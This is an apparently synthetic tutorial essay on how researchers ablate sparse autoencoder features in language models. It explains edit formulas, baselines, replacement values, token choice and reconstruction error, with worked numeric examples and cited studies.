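# Ablating a sparse autoencoder feature as evidence of its causal role

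## Sparse autoencoders, features and the causal claims made about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to express the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned parts called features. Many features are active on a recognizable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that trained networks carry out. To find out what a feature does, researchers often ablate it, which means switching it off while the model runs, and compare the output with that of a normal run. They can draw strong conclusions from this test. For example, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, label features essential, inert or harmful according to how removing them affects a model's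 accuracy.

### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, or h. This vector has 768 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers around one running total, the residual stream. The stream for a token starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process one token at a time, each read the stream and add their output back into it. After block i of the model the stream is therefore

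r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so an edit at one layer can alter the input of every layer after it.

A final linear map turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities for the next token. Many experiments track the gap between two logits, because it can change even when the model's answer doesn't. For example, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) gave models openings such as "The parents" and measured the gap between the logits for "are" and "is".

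When SAEs came into use, most researchers in the field thought that neurons, the individual entries in an MLP layer's activation vector, responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are present at once.

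Newer evidence somewhat weakens the case against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons account almost fully for how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. That set is about as small as the one they could build from SAE features. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output after its final projection, where the same task takes roughly a hundred times as many units. But the finding is about how many neurons a task involves, and a neuron in a small set can still respond to four unrelated things.

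### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The notation here follows Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The encoder f turns the activation vector into a code:

z = f(h)

The code has one entry per feature, the feature activation, and many more entries than h: 32,768 against 4,096 in the SAEs that Patel and colleagues used for Llama. Almost all of them are zero on any given token. The decoder then builds an approximation of h from the code:

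b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each column of the matrix D is a decoder direction d, the vector that one feature contributes, and b is a constant vector. The approximation is never perfect, and the part it misses is the reconstruction error:

e = h − (b + Dz)

It follows that h = b + Dz + e holds exactly, whatever the quality of the SAE.

As a made-up example, let h = (3, 2.5) and b = (0, 0), and let three features have decoder directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Suppose the encoder returns z = (1, 3, 0), so the last feature is inactive. The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4), and the error is (0.2, 0.1).

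A feature is a direction together with the encoder's rule for when and how strongly it is active. Some papers call it a "latent" instead. Only the product of activation and direction enters the sum, so doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the sum unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an activation value in one SAE need not be equivalent to the same value in another.

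Training adjusts f, D and b to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

‖h − b − Df(h)‖² + λΩ(z)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a penalty on active features, in the simplest case the sum of their activations, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. SAE variants differ mainly in how the encoder selects active features. A ReLU encoder sets every negative score to zero, and the penalty keeps the number of positive scores small. A TopK encoder keeps the k highest scores on each token and zeroes all others. A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any score below it.

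The penalty increases with the size of each activation, so the SAE learns to make activations too small. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1 and the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, the loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, which is below 1 for any positive λ. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An older name for it is "feature suppression", but from here on, "suppression" means the deliberate removal of a feature.

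An SAE is trained to compress activation vectors, and its training objective does not include the language model's output. It would therefore learn a pattern that later layers ignore just as well as one they use. Bricken and colleagues raised the concern that a feature might reflect structure in the text without affecting what the network does with it, and they used ablation to test this.

### Ablation and steering

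"Towards Monosemanticity" ablated a feature that is active on Arabic script, using a one-layer transformer and an SAE with 4,096 features trained on its 512 MLP neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The researchers ran the model up to the MLP, computed the feature's activation on every token, subtracted that activation times the decoder direction, and let the model finish. The model then gave lower probability to the Arabic-script tokens that followed. The only tokens whose probability rose were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

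That is good evidence that the direction matters to the output, but a one-layer model is an easy setting. Almost nothing happens after the MLP except the conversion to logits, so no later layer can react to the edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, appeared at about the same time and also reported features with predictable effects on a model's outputs.

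Bricken and colleagues also did the reverse of ablation, setting the Arabic feature to its highest observed value while the model continued the string "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". They reported that the samples matched their interpretation of the feature. This is an early case of steering, in which the researcher adds a feature or increases its activation.

One formula covers both operations. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, pick a target activation z′ for the feature and change the activation vector to

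h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

The edit is an ablation when z′ = 0 and steering when z′ is above z. To steer, they raised the activation by one, two or four standard deviations. In the made-up example above, ablating the feature with activation 3 gives h′ = (3, 2.5) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 0.1). This result still includes the error (0.2, 0.1), which some studies discard by making the edit differently.

Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it was already zero, so ablation tests what the feature contributed in that run. Steering can add a feature to text where it would never occur, or at a strength it never reaches, so it tests what effects the direction can have.

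### Four claims about a feature

Papers that report an ablation often slide between claims of quite different strength. The Arabic-script feature can serve for all of them.

The weakest claim about a feature is that it correlates with a behaviour, meaning that it is active when the behaviour occurs. Taxis gather outside a theatre as a play ends, so a passer-by could use them to predict the ending, but sending them away would not prolong the play. The activation counts for the Arabic feature establish only correlation.

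A claim of effect is the stronger claim that removing the feature changes the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't stop entirely. Bricken and colleagues showed such an effect when removing a feature lowered the probability of Arabic tokens.

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. The Arabic feature is probably not necessary in this sense, since the same SAE contains several other features for Arabic script. One of them is active on the prefix "al-" exactly where the main feature is inactive.

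The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the feature, meaning that the unmodified model relies on it for the purpose in its label. Things are often used without being necessary. A payroll clerk runs the payroll every month, but wages still arrive on time if a colleague covers the clerk's sick leave. A feature can also be necessary without serving the purpose in its label. Pulling a fuse marked "kitchen light" darkens the kitchen because the light needs that fuse, but the label is wrong if the fuse feeds the whole floor.

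A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if its presence is enough to produce the behaviour. A lit match is sufficient to set dry hay on fire, though not wet hay, and it is not necessary, since a lighter would also work. Ablation gives evidence about whether a feature is necessary, and steering about whether it is sufficient. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that both necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

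For groups of features researchers measure both by degree. Let m be the score on a task, such as the gap between two logits. Marks and colleagues keep a chosen group C of features and error terms, set everything else to its average value, and compute

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ the model with everything set to its average. A value near 1 means that the group suffices for the task. For necessity they do the opposite: they set the group to its average, keep the rest, and look for a value near 0. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 units preserved most of the performance of the small model Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Removing only a few features from the group was enough to wipe the performance out, even with all reconstruction errors left in place. This is about as clear a case of necessity as the SAE literature offers. It holds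 for short template sentences, and for the removed features jointly, not for each one alone.

Ablation may more commonly show that a feature affects the output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. An SAE on one late layer had a feature for each of the 16 names in the test. These features correlated strongly with the answer, with average activations of 30 to 52 when their name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name. Ablating one feature reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names, initially about 3.7, by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. With fifteen such features ablated at once, the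 model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts.

Munigety concludes that the features contribute but are not necessary, which seems right for these fifteen. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model needs name information in general. Each feature relates to a particular name, so removing all fifteen probably removes only one or two that are relevant to any single prompt, and a larger group might be necessary.

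Before running the experiment, Munigety set out three possible outcomes: necessity, contribution, and "pure correlation", which meant that ablation had no effect. That last label is too strong, because ablating a feature that the model uses but has a substitute for would also have no effect. A clear effect does not settle whether the original model uses the feature, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe edits that change a model's answer through a route that is dormant in the unmodified model, and they treat the question of which computations the original model uses as separate from whether an edit works.

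An ablation measures only how some behaviour changes when a feature is removed. Which of the four claims (correlation, effect, necessity or use) does that measurement support?

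## How a feature is removed: the edit, the replacement value and the tokens

The measured effect of ablating a feature depends partly on how the researcher removes it. The instruction "ablate feature 1" does not specify what happens to the reconstruction error, which value replaces the feature's activation, or which tokens the edit covers. Changing any of these choices can turn a large effect into none, or the reverse.

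### The steps of an ablation

The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer and encodes each token's activation vector h as a code z. The researcher then makes a second code, z′, which equals z except that the chosen feature has a new activation, usually zero. The researcher builds an edited activation vector h′ from z′, runs the later layers on h′ instead of h, and compares the output with that of a baseline run.

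Many SAEs work on rescaled activations, so the researcher has to convert a feature's contribution back into the model's units before subtracting it. For example, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on image encoders after subtracting the average activation and dividing by a constant α. A feature's contribution is then αzd, so subtracting zd would remove the wrong amount. The formulas below assume that z and d are already in the model's units.

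An ablation removes what a feature writes into the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that an ablation therefore cannot test a claim about which inputs activate the feature. Such a claim is about the encoder, which the ablation does not change.

### Two formulas for the edit

In the exact split h = b + Dz + e, the error e can either go or stay once the researcher has changed z to z′. Dropping it gives the replacement edit:

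h′ = b + Dz′

Keeping it gives h′ = b + Dz′ + e. Since e = h − b − Dz, the constant b cancels, and what remains is the error-preserving edit:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

For a single feature this reduces to the earlier formula h + (z′ − z)d, and setting z′ to zero gives

h′ = h − zd

To remove a group of features, the researcher subtracts the sum of their contributions, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does. The two formulas give vectors that differ by e, whichever feature the researcher removes.

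### Each edit needs its own baseline

Let F(h) be the model's output when the later layers run on h. Under the error-preserving edit, the effect of removing a feature is F(h − zd) − F(h), where the baseline F(h) is the output of the unmodified model. Li measures effects this way.

Under the replacement edit, the baseline run has to lose the error too. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features from Gemma-2-2B with this edit and compared each result with the model running on the full reconstruction, b + Dz. The two runs then differ only in whether the feature is present. A comparison with the untouched model would have added up two separate effects:

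F(b + Dz′) − F(h) = [F(b + Dz′) − F(b + Dz)] + [F(b + Dz) − F(h)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the feature from the reconstructed model. The second is the degradation caused by reconstruction, which does not depend on which feature is removed.

The second bracket matters most when feature effects are small. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing a feature from an aircraft classifier lowered the correct class's logit by an average of 0.098 across eight features, measured against the reconstruction. Reconstruction error could easily have obscured an effect of that size if the comparison had been with the unmodified classifier.

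Even with the right baseline, the replacement edit measures a feature's effect in a model that runs on the SAE's approximation at that layer. If the approximation already damages the behaviour, the effect is measured in a damaged model. The error-preserving edit is therefore the better default for a claim about the unmodified model, though it has its own weakness, which the example below shows.

### An edit that changes nothing

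Suppose a researcher attaches an SAE, suppresses no feature, and finds that the model behaves exactly as before. This can look like evidence that the SAE is harmless or accurate. Under the error-preserving edit it is neither, because z′ = z gives

h′ = h + D(z − z) = h

The result holds for any SAE, including one filled with random numbers, so "no effect without suppression" is true by construction. Checking it tests the researcher's software, since a program that lost the error or rounded the numbers badly would fail. But the check would miss a wrong scale factor, because without suppression the factor multiplies zero. It also doesn't show how large the error is or whether the model depends on it.

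The same test is informative with the replacement edit. Leaving every feature alone gives h′ = b + Dz = h − e, so any change in the output comes from losing the error. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses both edits. It runs the policy on the plain reconstruction to check the SAE's accuracy, then switches to error-preserving edits to test individual features. This division seems sensible, since error-preserving edits cannot check the SAE's accuracy.

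### A worked example

Let h = (4, 3) and b = (0, 0), and let two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The encoder returns z = (3, 2.5), so the reconstruction is (3, 2.5) and the error is e = (1, 0.5). The table shows the sum of the two coordinates and the output of a later unit that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5.

| Input to the later layers | Vector | Sum | Does the unit fire? |
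|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched activation vector | (4, 3) | 7 | Yes |
| Reconstruction, no feature removed | (3, 2.5) | 5.5 | Yes |
| Feature 1 removed, replacement edit | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | No |
| Feature 1 removed, error-preserving edit | (1, 3) | 4 | Yes |

Removing feature 1 lowers the sum from 7 to 4 under the error-preserving edit, a drop of 3, which is exactly the feature's activation. The replacement edit lowers the sum to 2.5, a drop of 4.5, but reconstruction alone accounts for 1.5 of that. The proper baseline for the replacement edit is therefore 5.5, and the drop from there is also 3.

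The two edits agree here because the sum is linear, so the error adds the same amount to both runs and cancels. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so the edits can disagree there, as they do for the unit with a threshold. That unit fires on both the untouched vector and the reconstruction. The replacement edit stops it from firing, so feature 1 looks essential. The error-preserving edit leaves the first coordinate at 1 and the unit keeps firing, so feature 1 looks inert. A better baseline would not remove the disagreement, because each edit is already compared with the right one.

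The two edits differ in how they treat the 1 that the SAE left out of the first coordinate. If the feature's true strength was 4 and the encoder recorded only 3, as shrinkage would predict, the error-preserving edit removed three quarters of the feature and the replacement edit removed all of it. If the 1 came from something else, the replacement edit removed that as well as the feature. Which edit is right depends on what the error contains. Running both takes little extra work and at least shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

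### The replacement value

Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over some dataset. Resample ablation uses the feature's value on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation takes the value from a closely matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a further choice: the constant that does the least damage. Let M(X) be the model's normal output on an input X, and M(X, a) its output when some component has the fixed value a. For a loss function L that measures how far the two outputs are apart, optimal ablation uses

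a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

There is no formula for a*, so they search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

Their reason is that replacing a component's value deletes the information it carried about the input and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A measure of importance should count only the harm from the deletion.

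Zero, the mean, a random resample and the optimal constant all delete everything the component carried about the input, because none of them depends on that input. Any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must therefore come from spoofing. The optimal constant never has a higher expected loss than the others, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value.

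Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on sentences like the "Mary and Tom" example. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component came from the zero itself rather than from the missing information.

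That figure does not carry over to SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. An attention head outputs a nonzero vector on practically every token, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is not inherently a neutral value for such a component.

### When zero is a natural value

Setting a sparse feature to zero gives it the value it has on most tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE had about a million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so the average feature was at zero on more than 99.9% of tokens.

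The choice of replacement value often matters little because a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most tokens. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, with an average activation of 5 when active, its mean over the dataset is 0.005, and a random resample returns zero 999 times out of 1,000. If the dataset is general text, zero, mean and resample ablation therefore make nearly the same edit.

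A replacement value that is normal across a dataset can still be abnormal on a particular token. On a page of Arabic, removing the main Arabic-script feature leaves every other sign of Arabic in place, and the later layers may never have received that combination in training. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the edited vector can lie outside the model's natural range even when the reconstruction error is kept. The risk probably grows when the researcher removes many features at once, or one that nearly always occurs with another.

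Some features are also not very sparse. In one of Li's settings, a middle layer of the image encoder DINOv2, an average of 552 out of 6,144 features (9%) were active on each token, so the most frequently active features must be active on more than 9% of tokens. A feature that is active on nearly every token works partly as a constant offset, and later layers may rely on that offset. Zero is then as unusual a value for the feature as it is for an attention head's output.

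Normalization can distort the result of an ablation even when the feature is rare. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so shrinking one part enlarges the rest. In the worked example, h = (4, 3) has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). After the error-preserving edit the vector is (1, 3), which rescales to about (0.32, 0.95). The second coordinate rises from 0.6 to 0.95 even though the researcher didn't edit feature 2. If the output changes, part of the change may come from this enlargement of the rest of the stream.

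Negative values are a clearer case, because the encoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* use ReLU and cannot return them. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for errors in computer code to −5 times its highest observed value. Given a program with a misspelled variable, the model then predicted the result the program would have produced without the mistake. This is striking evidence that the direction relates to errors, but it comes from steering with a negative value, so it doesn't show what the model would do if the feature were merely absent.

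### When zero and mean ablation disagree

A component's activation on any input is its mean plus a deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this difference to explain why the two methods can rank attention heads differently.

The effect of mean ablation on an SAE feature depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on every prompt in a test about capital cities and is almost always zero elsewhere. Its mean over general text is close to zero, so replacing the activation with that mean removes nearly all of it. Replacing it with the mean over the test prompts, which is 5, changes nothing. This second experiment tests whether the model needs the feature's variation between prompts. Here there is none, so the experiment leaves open whether the model needs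 the feature to answer questions about capitals.

Mean ablation can also add a feature to tokens where it was inactive. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write the edit on each token as (r − z)d, where z is the feature's activation on that token and r is its mean activation over the prompts of a task. Where the feature was inactive, z is zero and the edit adds rd.

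*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) directly compares setting units to zero with setting them to an average activation, though it uses ordinary model units rather than SAE features. For each of a range of grammatical rules, the researchers located the 1% of units most involved, ablated them with each method, and measured how far the model's accuracy on grammar fell. In five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

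A correlation of 0.541 means that the result of one method accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. The likely reason is that average activations in GPT-2 were often well away from zero, whereas in the five families they were around 0.0001 or less, so the two methods made almost the same edit there. The experiment used a single average over all units, which may not be typical of any one unit, so it is not the cleanest test of mean ablation. Still, a researcher can check the feature's mean on the test prompts and use zero ablation alone if the mean is close to zero. If it is not, the researcher should report both zero and mean ablation and explain what each one tests.

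Li prefers ablation to steering because ablation has no strength to tune. This is an advantage, since researchers cannot pick the strength that best supports their interpretation. But the size of the edit still depends on how strongly the input activates the feature.

### Which tokens to edit

The model predicts the next token from the last token's residual stream. If the feature is removed only there, later attention layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens, where the feature is intact. Editing only the last token therefore tests whether the prediction depends on the feature at that position and layer, while editing all tokens tests whether it depends on the feature anywhere in the prompt at that layer.

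Removing a feature only from the last token can miss much of its effect. Guo and colleagues selected features for tasks such as naming a country's capital, in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated the effect of removing each feature from every token except the first, while keeping the reconstruction error. The effect was more than negligible for 548 combinations of feature and task, and in 213 of these the feature was never active on the last token.

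For those 213, a last-token ablation would subtract zero times d, so the researcher would record "no effect" whatever the feature does at other tokens. The 548 effects are estimates from the model's gradients, and the threshold for "more than negligible" was low, at a thousandth of a standard deviation of the answer's log-probability. But gradient estimates had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, so most of these effects are probably real, though often small.

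Small contributions on many tokens can add up. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the outputs of whole layers with those from a contrasting prompt. Replacing the attention output of layer 18 on just the last token had no visible effect, but when the replacement covered all 34 tokens at once, layer 18 became one of the main contributors. The paper's explanation is that layer 18's influence is spread over several tokens, with too little on any one to register.

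A last-token edit is still the right choice if the researcher can show that the earlier tokens no longer matter. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) does this for three-digit addition. Switching off attention in every layer from layer 16 or earlier destroyed the model's accuracy, but starting at layer 17 left it essentially unchanged. Information can't move between tokens without attention, so by layer 17 the last token must already hold everything the answer needs. For this task, editing only the last token is therefore enough from layer 17 on. The result doesn't carry over to other tasks, which may need information from earlier tokens until much later layers.

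Editing every position can disturb text unrelated to the behaviour. Zero ablation of a sparse feature limits this disturbance because it changes only the tokens where the feature is active. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits an image model, restricts the edit further. It ranks the image patches by the feature's activation and edits the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures the effect of removal only at positions where the feature is active, averages over them, and excludes features with fewer than five such positions.

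A researcher who edits a feature on all tokens should also report how many of those tokens it was active on. The edit may change forty activations or only one, and a null result from removing a single weak activation is weak evidence that the feature has no causal role.

### Encoding the edited vector again

An ablated feature often still activates when h′ is passed back through the encoder as a check. This does not necessarily mean that the edit failed, because the encoder is not an exact inverse of the decoder.

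In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the activation of feature i is

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a vector of encoder weights and cᵢ a constant. Subtracting zd for an active feature, with encoder weights w, lowers that feature's own score by z(w · d). The encoder will then return

max(0, z(1 − w · d))

This is zero only if w · d is at least 1. In the worked example, the result depends on the encoder. An encoder that subtracts 1 from the first coordinate turns 4 into 3, and on the edited vector (1, 3) it returns 0 for feature 1. An encoder that instead multiplies the first coordinate by 0.75 also turns 4 into 3, but on the edited vector it returns 0.75, so feature 1 would still seem active. Subtracting again until the reading reaches zero would remove more than the contribution the SAE originally assigned to the feature.

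Other features can also change. The score of each feature i moves by −z(wᵢ · d), so features whose encoder weights overlap positively with the removed direction become weaker, and those with a negative overlap become stronger or switch on. In a TopK encoder, if the removed feature drops out of the top k, the feature that ranked just below them takes its place. The new code can therefore differ from z′ in several entries, although the researcher changed only one.

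A second pass through the whole SAE also compounds its errors. Suppose the encoder subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and 0.5 from the second, which gives the original z = (3, 2.5). The replacement edit gave (0, 2.5). Encoding and decoding that vector gives (0, 2), so feature 2 loses another 0.5 even though only feature 1 was edited.

This problem arises when researchers edit several layers in one run. *ReSAE* (2026) notes that SAEs at later layers then receive vectors altered by earlier replacements, and these vectors can drift away from the data on which the SAEs were trained. Using stored codes from a normal run avoids the drift but can remove the same contribution twice. If the stream carries feature 1 unchanged from one layer to the next, an error-preserving edit at the first layer takes the first coordinate from 4 to 1. Subtracting the stored contribution of 3 again at the next layer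 takes it to −2, which no longer ablates anything the model contained. Encoding afresh at each layer is usually the less flawed option, as long as the researcher keeps the error.

When the edit is at one layer and the prompt is fixed, the researcher can reuse the codes from the normal run for every token, because the activation vectors at that layer depend only on the layers below it, which the edit doesn't affect. When the model generates its own text, the edit can change the first word of the answer, which changes the context for every later word. The researcher must then encode each new token as it appears.

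## What the reconstruction error still carries after a feature is removed

An error-preserving edit prevents reconstruction damage from affecting the result by adding the whole reconstruction error back to the model's activations. That error may contain part of the concept the researcher meant to remove. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature that is active on French text, and the model goes on writing French. The model may not need the information that the text is French, or the error may still contain enough of that information. In the second case, the concept in the feature's label still affects the output even though the vector zd is inert.

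### Does the error matter to the model?

Early evidence suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and, for comparison, moved the stream the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another). Shrinkage did not explain the gap. One worrying possibility was that SAEs systematically lose the information most important to the model's predictions.

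Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of the gap to the choice of comparison. Real activation vectors vary far more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction doesn't reflect this. They instead generated random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, meaning the same spread and correlations between entries, and moved the stream along the difference between two of them. Over about 2 million tokens, this did nearly as much damage at layer 6 as the reconstruction did. The match was less consistent at other layers, and they did not explain why.

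The fairer baseline makes SAE errors look ordinary, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Lee and Heimersheim point out that if activation vectors are sums of features, the difference between two of them is a mixture of the features in which they differ. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture could also be a mixture of real features. If so, an edit that preserves the error might leave part of a concept in place when a researcher is trying to remove it.

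### What the error is made of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear map predicts an SAE's reconstruction error e from the activation vector h. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 (the 2B and 9B models) and Llama-3.1-8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors from general text. They fitted the matrix W on 150,000 of these vectors to bring Wh as close as possible to e, then checked its predictions on the rest.

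A linear map from h predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, with a range from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A plausible reason is that the SAE lacks many features. Their contributions end up in the error, where a linear map can recover them from h. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, which are sets of directions together with all their combinations.

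They also checked whether W was merely undoing shrinkage, since the reconstructions in Gemma were about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If it were, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and h would be near 1. It was around 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the main explanation, though some features could still be shrunk more than others.

As SAEs get wider at a fixed sparsity, the linearly predictable part of the error shrinks, but the unpredictable part stays about the same size in the middle layers. At layer 20 of the 9B model, Engels and colleagues ran the model on the reconstruction plus one part of the error at a time and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would predict, so a researcher can't treat either as harmless.

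Errors on individual tokens were also predictable from one SAE to another, and larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. Repeating an ablation with a larger SAE is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because the concept may be in the error both times.

All this concerns the error as a whole and doesn't establish that the error contains any given concept, though some settings make that more likely. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs left a larger error with more linearly predictable structure, which they could in principle have learned as features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors. A null result on medical notes or disguised prompts therefore deserves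 extra suspicion if the SAE was trained on ordinary web text.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features and found that three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining around 71% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even an SAE with zero error can split a single direction badly. In its construction, a vector av, where v has length 1, is the sum of two features whose directions lean away from v on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. If each leans by 60 degrees, both have activation a. Removing one leaves half of the original vector along v and adds a sideways component of about 0.87a that the original vector did not have. The researcher would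 have removed only half the concept and disturbed something else, even though the reconstruction error was zero.

### Error nodes in circuits

Marks and colleagues included errors as well as features as nodes in their circuits for subject–verb agreement, so they could remove either. Removing all the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and capped its performance however many features the circuit included. Removing the errors of attention and MLP layers did less harm. This makes sense because a residual-stream SAE has to reproduce the accumulated output of all earlier layers, and its error is whatever part of that output it fails to reproduce.

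The errors alone could not sustain agreement, though, since removing a few features eliminated the performance even with every error left in place. A large effect from removing the error therefore does not prove that the error would mask the removal of a feature.

In preliminary experiments from 2025, other researchers studied what the errors contribute to agreement in Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness, the measure of sufficiency introduced earlier (1 for the full model), fell to 0.13. They kept the errors averaged and returned about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original activations. Faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

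Much of what the errors contribute may thus reach the output through ordinary features in later layers. If so, when a researcher removes a feature for plural subjects at layer 12, the model can still compute plural features at layer 18 from the error that remains. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers kept only about a third of the prompts, those on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. Restoring late features could also repair the output if averaging the errors had disturbed the residual stream without removing any information about grammatical number.

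Errors raise a similar problem in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the outputs of MLP layers. The graphs include whatever the transcoders miss as error nodes. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traced to the tokens of the same prompt is 37%.

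Ameisen and colleagues also describe a model refusing a request for malware that was disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the features related to refusal. A null result from ablating a "malware" feature on that prompt would therefore be very weak evidence about what caused the refusal.

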